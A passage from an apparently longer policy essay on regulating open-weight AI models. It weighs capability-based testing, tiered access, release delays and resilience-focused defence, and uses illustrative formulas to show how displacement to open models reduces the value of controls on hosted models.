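Such controls would reverse a policy that has served China well. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and Zixuan Li, a director at Z.ai, said in November 2025 that the company had to publish weights to get people abroad to use its models. Uren still thinks that Beijing will become uncomfortable as Chinese companies release powerful hacking tools with safeguards that are easy to remove. Chinese officials may also want to keep valuable technology from competitors.

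No such limit stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. If Beijing imposes one, criminals everywhere will wait longer for new models, and so will the defenders and businesses that depend on them. A limit would not reduce the danger that worries Amodei most, which is that a Chinese developer will secretly train a powerful model and give it only to the country's armed forces and security services.

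## Proposals to set controls by a model's capability

Several proposals would base controls on a model's capabilities rather than its country of origin, which is a poor guide to the harm it could do. One would put every sufficiently capable model, open or hosted, through the same mandatory tests. Another would let test results decide how openly a developer may share the weights. A third would keep open releases a year or two behind hosted ones. Testing has the widest support, and even some opponents of restrictions accept it. But all three proposals work badly when a developer abroad refuses to take part, which is one reason other writers prefer defences that work against any model.

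### The same tests for every capable model

In the reply Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei proposed testing models before release for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for alignment problems (behaviour the developer did not intend). He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The tests would show whether a particular open model was more dangerous than a hosted one, so lawmakers would not have to assume that it was.

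Amodei did not specify in July who would run the tests or which models they would cover. According to Coin Insider, his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for outside auditors to examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government would be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed, much as the US aviation regulator can ground unsafe aircraft.

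The comparison with aircraft fits hosted models better than open ones. A regulator can ground an aircraft already in service, and a government can order a provider to switch off a hosted model. Nobody can recall published weights, so the power to reverse a release does very little for an open model, and testing has to come before release. A compute threshold could also miss dangerous models. Kimi K2 probably fell well below the EU's threshold, and Z.ai greatly improved GLM-5.3's hacking ability without training a new base model. Giving a short capability test to any model that might be close to the limit would catch more of them.

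The timing of tests matters for the same reason. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes two versions of a Massachusetts bill. The version Anthropic backed required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version. A six-month schedule suits a hosted model, because the provider can act on a bad result at any time. If an open-weight model were published between two rounds of testing, a bad result would come too late to stop its release.

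In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a federal law: testing and auditing, risk assessments, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Embedded evaluators, who have access much like an employee's, could be especially useful for open-weight models because they could find a problem months before the developer has to decide whether to publish the weights. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with them.

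A federal law is still some way off. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and could pass a bill, but the White House might oppose it.

David Sacks has called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He objects that models would queue for approval and that China would not accept the same constraints (Fortune, 2026). The queue need not be long if the law exempts weaker models, because few companies train frontier ones, but the objection about China is harder to answer.

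### When a developer abroad refuses the tests

Tech Policy Press points out that most developers of frontier-class open weights, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot, are outside the US government's reach. If a developer refused testing, AISI and CAISI could still test any model that has a public API, as they did with Kimi K3. But they could not make the developer wait for the results or act on them.

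MacCarthy would ban models that fail the tests. The US would enforce the ban against download sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a foreign developer that refused the tests would lose access to the American market. He compares this to laws on guns and child abuse images, which governments enforce even though some criminals ignore them. The images are the closer comparison because, like models, they are files that anyone can copy easily. Laws against them have kept them off ordinary websites, though not off the internet entirely, and a ban on a dangerous model could have a similar effect.

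MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach hosts and developers in other countries, so he proposes cooperating with China. The US and China already work together against child abuse networks and scam centres. Amodei also thinks testing has to be global to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China has an interest in preventing them too. Cooperation seems plausible against a pandemic virus, which could spread to China as easily as anywhere else, but less plausible against hacking, since both governments use the same skills for espionage.

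Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the US would negotiate better if it had strong open models of its own. If the US proposed joint rules for open-weight models but had none capable enough to be covered, China might see the rules as a pretext for holding back Chinese industry. Hedlin wants the government to promise American developers tens of billions of dollars, payable only when they deliver open models that meet set performance and safety standards. He also suggests that the leading closed labs sell American open-weight developers the right to distil their models.

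This plan would release more capable weights, so its effect on misuse depends on the safety standard. A standard that measured only how often the released model refuses harmful requests would reward a safeguard that anyone can remove.

### Letting test results decide how openly a model is shared

Under a pass-or-fail test, a developer can only publish a model's weights or keep them private. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose several levels of access in between. They were responding to a situation in which one company could withhold a model as too dangerous while another published a similar one. In 2025, for example, Anthropic warned that its hosted Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated R1, an open-weight model, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, though Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks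 did not measure the risk Anthropic had warned about.

Under this proposal, government bodies such as AISI would set the danger thresholds and the testing methods. Specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons would help define realistic threats, and security agencies could contribute classified information. Developers would have to assess their models against these standards before release. This assessment could take the form of a safety case, in which the developer makes precise claims about a model's safety, gives evidence for each and explains why the evidence is sufficient.

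| What the assessment finds | Who gets access | Form of access |
|---|---|---|
| The model is below the danger thresholds | Anyone | Public download |
| The model is above a threshold but has clear scientific value | Researchers with checked credentials | Restricted download, with security conditions |
| Researchers can do useful work without the weights | Approved researchers and developers | A "sandbox", where they use the model without handling its raw weights |
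| No form of release is safe | Nobody outside the developer | None |

Özcan and colleagues expect that many existing models could stay fully open. They also accept that future models might become too dangerous for any level of release, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

Restricted downloads would follow the example of UK Biobank, which checks researchers before giving them access to health and genetic data. A leak would be worse for a dangerous model than for most research data, because anyone who obtained the weights could use them to harm the public. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked from a restricted release of this kind. A sandbox avoids this problem, but it is a form of hosting, because people can use the model only on somebody else's servers. The restricted download would therefore be the only new option between open and closed, and it would be the hardest level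 to keep secure.

The proposal is weakest on foreign developers. Özcan and colleagues look to the international network of AI safety institutes to agree on common standards, but the institutes have different priorities and no power over a company in another country. A developer that declined to follow the standards could release its model at the most open level, regardless of what the tests would have found. The EU could fine it under the AI Act, but only if the model fell under the Act's rules for systemic risk.

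### Keeping open releases a year or two behind

Governments could delay open releases instead of judging each model separately. *Some thoughts on open-source AI (copied over from a recent twitter thread)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that open models would ideally lag the frontier by a year or two, so that the world could evaluate big risks and prepare for them. The post puts more weight on hostile states than on terrorists, and gives the example of North Korea becoming able to kill billions of people.

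Open models already lag behind the frontier without any rule requiring it. *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap at about six months and says it has been stable for several years, and AISI's estimate for hacking was four to seven months. To reach a gap of one to two years, open developers would have to wait another 5 to 20 months. Current voluntary delays are far shorter, such as Moonshot's 11 days for Kimi K3.

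A delay would begin with the release of a hosted model with similar abilities. Someone would have to decide which models are similar, and estimates of the lag for GLM-5.2 alone ranged from three months to almost seven. A government body such as CAISI would be better placed to decide than the developer, who would want the earliest possible date.

A fixed waiting period is flawed because it treats all dangers alike. It would delay harmless models, yet still allow dangerous ones to be released as soon as it ended, whether or not anyone had prepared for them. The delay would probably help more against hacking than against biological weapons. Software makers can fix many flaws in a year, but the post calls human bodies a roughly fixed and very vulnerable target. The delay could be more useful if its length depended on tests of the danger and the state of the defences.

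A foreign developer that ignored the delay would benefit by having the best open model on the market until everyone else's waiting period ended.

### How displacement changes the value of a hosted control

All three proposals are partly a response to displacement, since a control on hosted models achieves less when blocked users can turn to an open one. A simple formula shows how much less:

Harm prevented = total harm × share using hosted models × fraction blocked × (1 − fraction displaced)

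The figures in the next table are illustrative, not measured. They set the total harm from each crime at 100.

| | Share using hosted models | Fraction blocked | Fraction displaced | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Advanced intrusion | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 43.2 |

In the phishing example, people using hosted models cause 70 of the 100 units of harm, and the control blocks 60 percent of that, or 42 units. But nine in ten blocked fraudsters continue with another model, so the control prevents only 4.2 units. The same control prevents about ten times as much harm from advanced intrusions, mainly because few blocked intruders can find a good enough substitute.

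Better open models reduce this advantage because more blocked intruders can switch to them and more intruders start with them. The next table keeps the fraction blocked at 0.6 and changes the other two figures.

| Open models' ability at advanced intrusion | Share using hosted models | Fraction displaced | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 0.9 | 0.2 | 43.2 |
| Catching up | 0.8 | 0.5 | 24.0 |
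| Nearly equal | 0.7 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| Good enough for almost every attacker | 0.7 | 0.9 | 4.2 |

By the last row, the control is no more effective against intrusions than against phishing. It can become more effective again if a new hosted model is able to break into networks that no open model can. Displacement is then low for those attacks until open models catch up.

In the phishing example, the formula also shows that reducing displacement could help more than improving the provider's own controls. If the provider blocked 90 percent of the harm instead of 60 percent, the amount prevented would rise from 4.2 to 6.3. If the provider still blocked 60 percent, but other companies adopted similar controls and displacement fell from 0.9 to 0.8, the amount prevented would double to 8.4.

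Two of the assumptions may make the control on phishing look less effective than it is. The first is that both crimes do the same total harm. If phishing did ten times as much harm as advanced intrusions, the control would prevent 42 units, almost as much as the 43.2 in the intrusion example. The second is that displaced users do as much harm as before, but members of criminal forums in the Cambridge study complained that their substitute models were slower and less useful. If displaced fraudsters did 80 percent as much harm with the substitute, the control would prevent 42 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 11.8 units.

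### What one developer's delay prevents

Displacement also limits what a single open-weight developer can achieve by waiting, because people who want the model can use a rival's. The matching formula is:

Harm prevented = extra harm the release would cause during the delay × share of the delay that passes before a rival publishes an equivalent model

Suppose a developer waits 12 months, and publishing at once would have added 100 units of harm, spread evenly over the year. These numbers are illustrative too. If no rival publishes an equivalent model, the delay prevents all 100 units. If a rival does so after three months, it prevents only 25. With an 80 percent chance of that rival and a 20 percent chance of none all year, the expected result is:

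(0.8 × 25) + (0.2 × 100) = 40

If a rival were certain to publish after one month, the delay would prevent only about 8 units. The developer would also lose customers to the rival for the remaining 11 months, so it would have little reason to wait alone.

Recent releases suggest that the pessimistic figures are often realistic. While OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss, Alibaba and Moonshot released models so capable that, according to OpenAI, gpt-oss was no longer a significant step forward in biology. A rival model can also give attackers what they need without matching every capability. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) discussed a security firm's claim that GLM-5.2 had equalled Mythos. Fortune doubted that it had done so in every respect, but thought it could spot many of the same software flaws, which would make it an equivalent for an attacker who only wanted to find those flaws. Z.ai had released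 GLM-5.2 less than ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

A delay is most useful when the developer is well ahead of every other open-weight developer. It is also more useful if all the leading developers wait, but again, one of them may refuse.

The formula does not account for defenders using the delay to fix flaws, which would reduce the damage the model does even after its release. Project Glasswing's slow progress on open-source software suggests that a delay does not guarantee these fixes.

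### The case for open models at the frontier

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that policy should not enforce any capability gap between hosted and open models. Weeks before the essay came out, OpenAI had released its open model gpt-oss two days ahead of GPT-5, its more capable hosted model. Meta had suggested that it might keep its most advanced future models closed. The essay treats both as signs that companies were settling into a pattern of keeping frontier models closed and releasing only less capable ones openly.

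It mainly argues that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to restrict powerful open models. Under this approach, governments would permit these models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Estimates of that risk should account for their own uncertainty. A small, speculative chance of catastrophe would not justify a restriction, because the harms of restricting a model are much more certain.

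Those drawbacks include dependence on a few large companies, which the essay calls "digital feudalism". With open weights, a hospital can inspect a model, adapt it and run it without sending patients' data to the developer. By August 2025, people had shared more than 38,000 adapted versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. The essay also argues that rules on licensing, exports and liability favour closed developers, who can comply more easily because they control how people use their models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that if the US penalised open models, other countries would take the lead in them.

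Part of the evidence is now out of date. In August 2025, the essay could describe the advantage that the best models gave wrongdoers as negligible. Anthropic discovered the Chinese espionage campaign the next month, and by late 2026 an open-weight model could break into some simulated company networks by itself. There is still too little public evidence to tell whether the advantage is negligible for biological weapons.

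Requiring strong evidence is also harder to defend for an irreversible decision, because the evidence may arrive too late.

The essay is closer to the testing proposals than its title suggests. It would accept, if necessary, a rule requiring frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the results with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and record the reasons for their decision. It differs from the proposals mainly on what should happen when the tests are inconclusive. Özcan and colleagues would hold the model back until its developer had shown it was safe to release, whereas the essay would let the developer release it unless the government had good evidence of danger.

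### Spending the effort on defence

Uren goes further and calls the attempt to keep dangerous models away from wrongdoers "unwinnable". He wrote in June 2026, after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated. He argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He therefore recommends that they put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing public and private computer systems.

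That world had not arrived by December. Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 in simulated network attacks, but the largest open models need far more memory than a desktop computer has. Another item in Uren's newsletter describes Operation Endgame, an international police campaign that has repeatedly shut down criminal malware services. Some returned within months, but their customers still had to spend time and effort rebuilding their attacks. Uren compares the work to mowing a lawn, which is worth doing even though the grass grows back. Controls on hosted models could be worth keeping for the same reason.

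In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the fullest case for resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that efforts to stop dangerous models from spreading depend on a single chokepoint. Controls on nuclear weapons could work because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent, and rivals can match a frontier model within months. To keep the controls working, governments would have to restrict more and more, from open weights to ordinary API access. A breakthrough that made training much cheaper could still make them ineffective.

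Resilience works whichever model the attacker uses, so displacement does not weaken it. In the intrusion example, the hosted control prevents only 8.4 units of harm once open models nearly match hosted ones, while better network security that stopped a fifth of all intrusions would prevent 20 units.

For cybersecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan propose AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and extending rewards for reporting flaws beyond technology companies' products. They point to fuzzers, programs that find software flaws by feeding in huge numbers of unexpected inputs. Anyone can download fuzzers for free, and they have long been better than people at finding some flaws, but defenders adopted them widely and software became safer. The change was still disruptive, and in the early years of the internet teenagers could bring down major websites.

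For biology, the proposed measures apply after someone has received advice from a model. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders better, and governments could track access to dangerous materials. Trusted experts could also try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find the gaps before a criminal does.

Resilience also has limits. Better network security, for instance, does not help someone whose classmates share a fake nude picture of them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that pre-release evaluations, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They mainly object to treating restriction as the chief defence.

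In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. One explanation for the neglect, given in the Knight essay, is that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can act against a handful of AI companies with a single order. Those companies also bear most of the cost of restrictions, while someone else has to fund resilience measures such as replacing a hospital's old computers.
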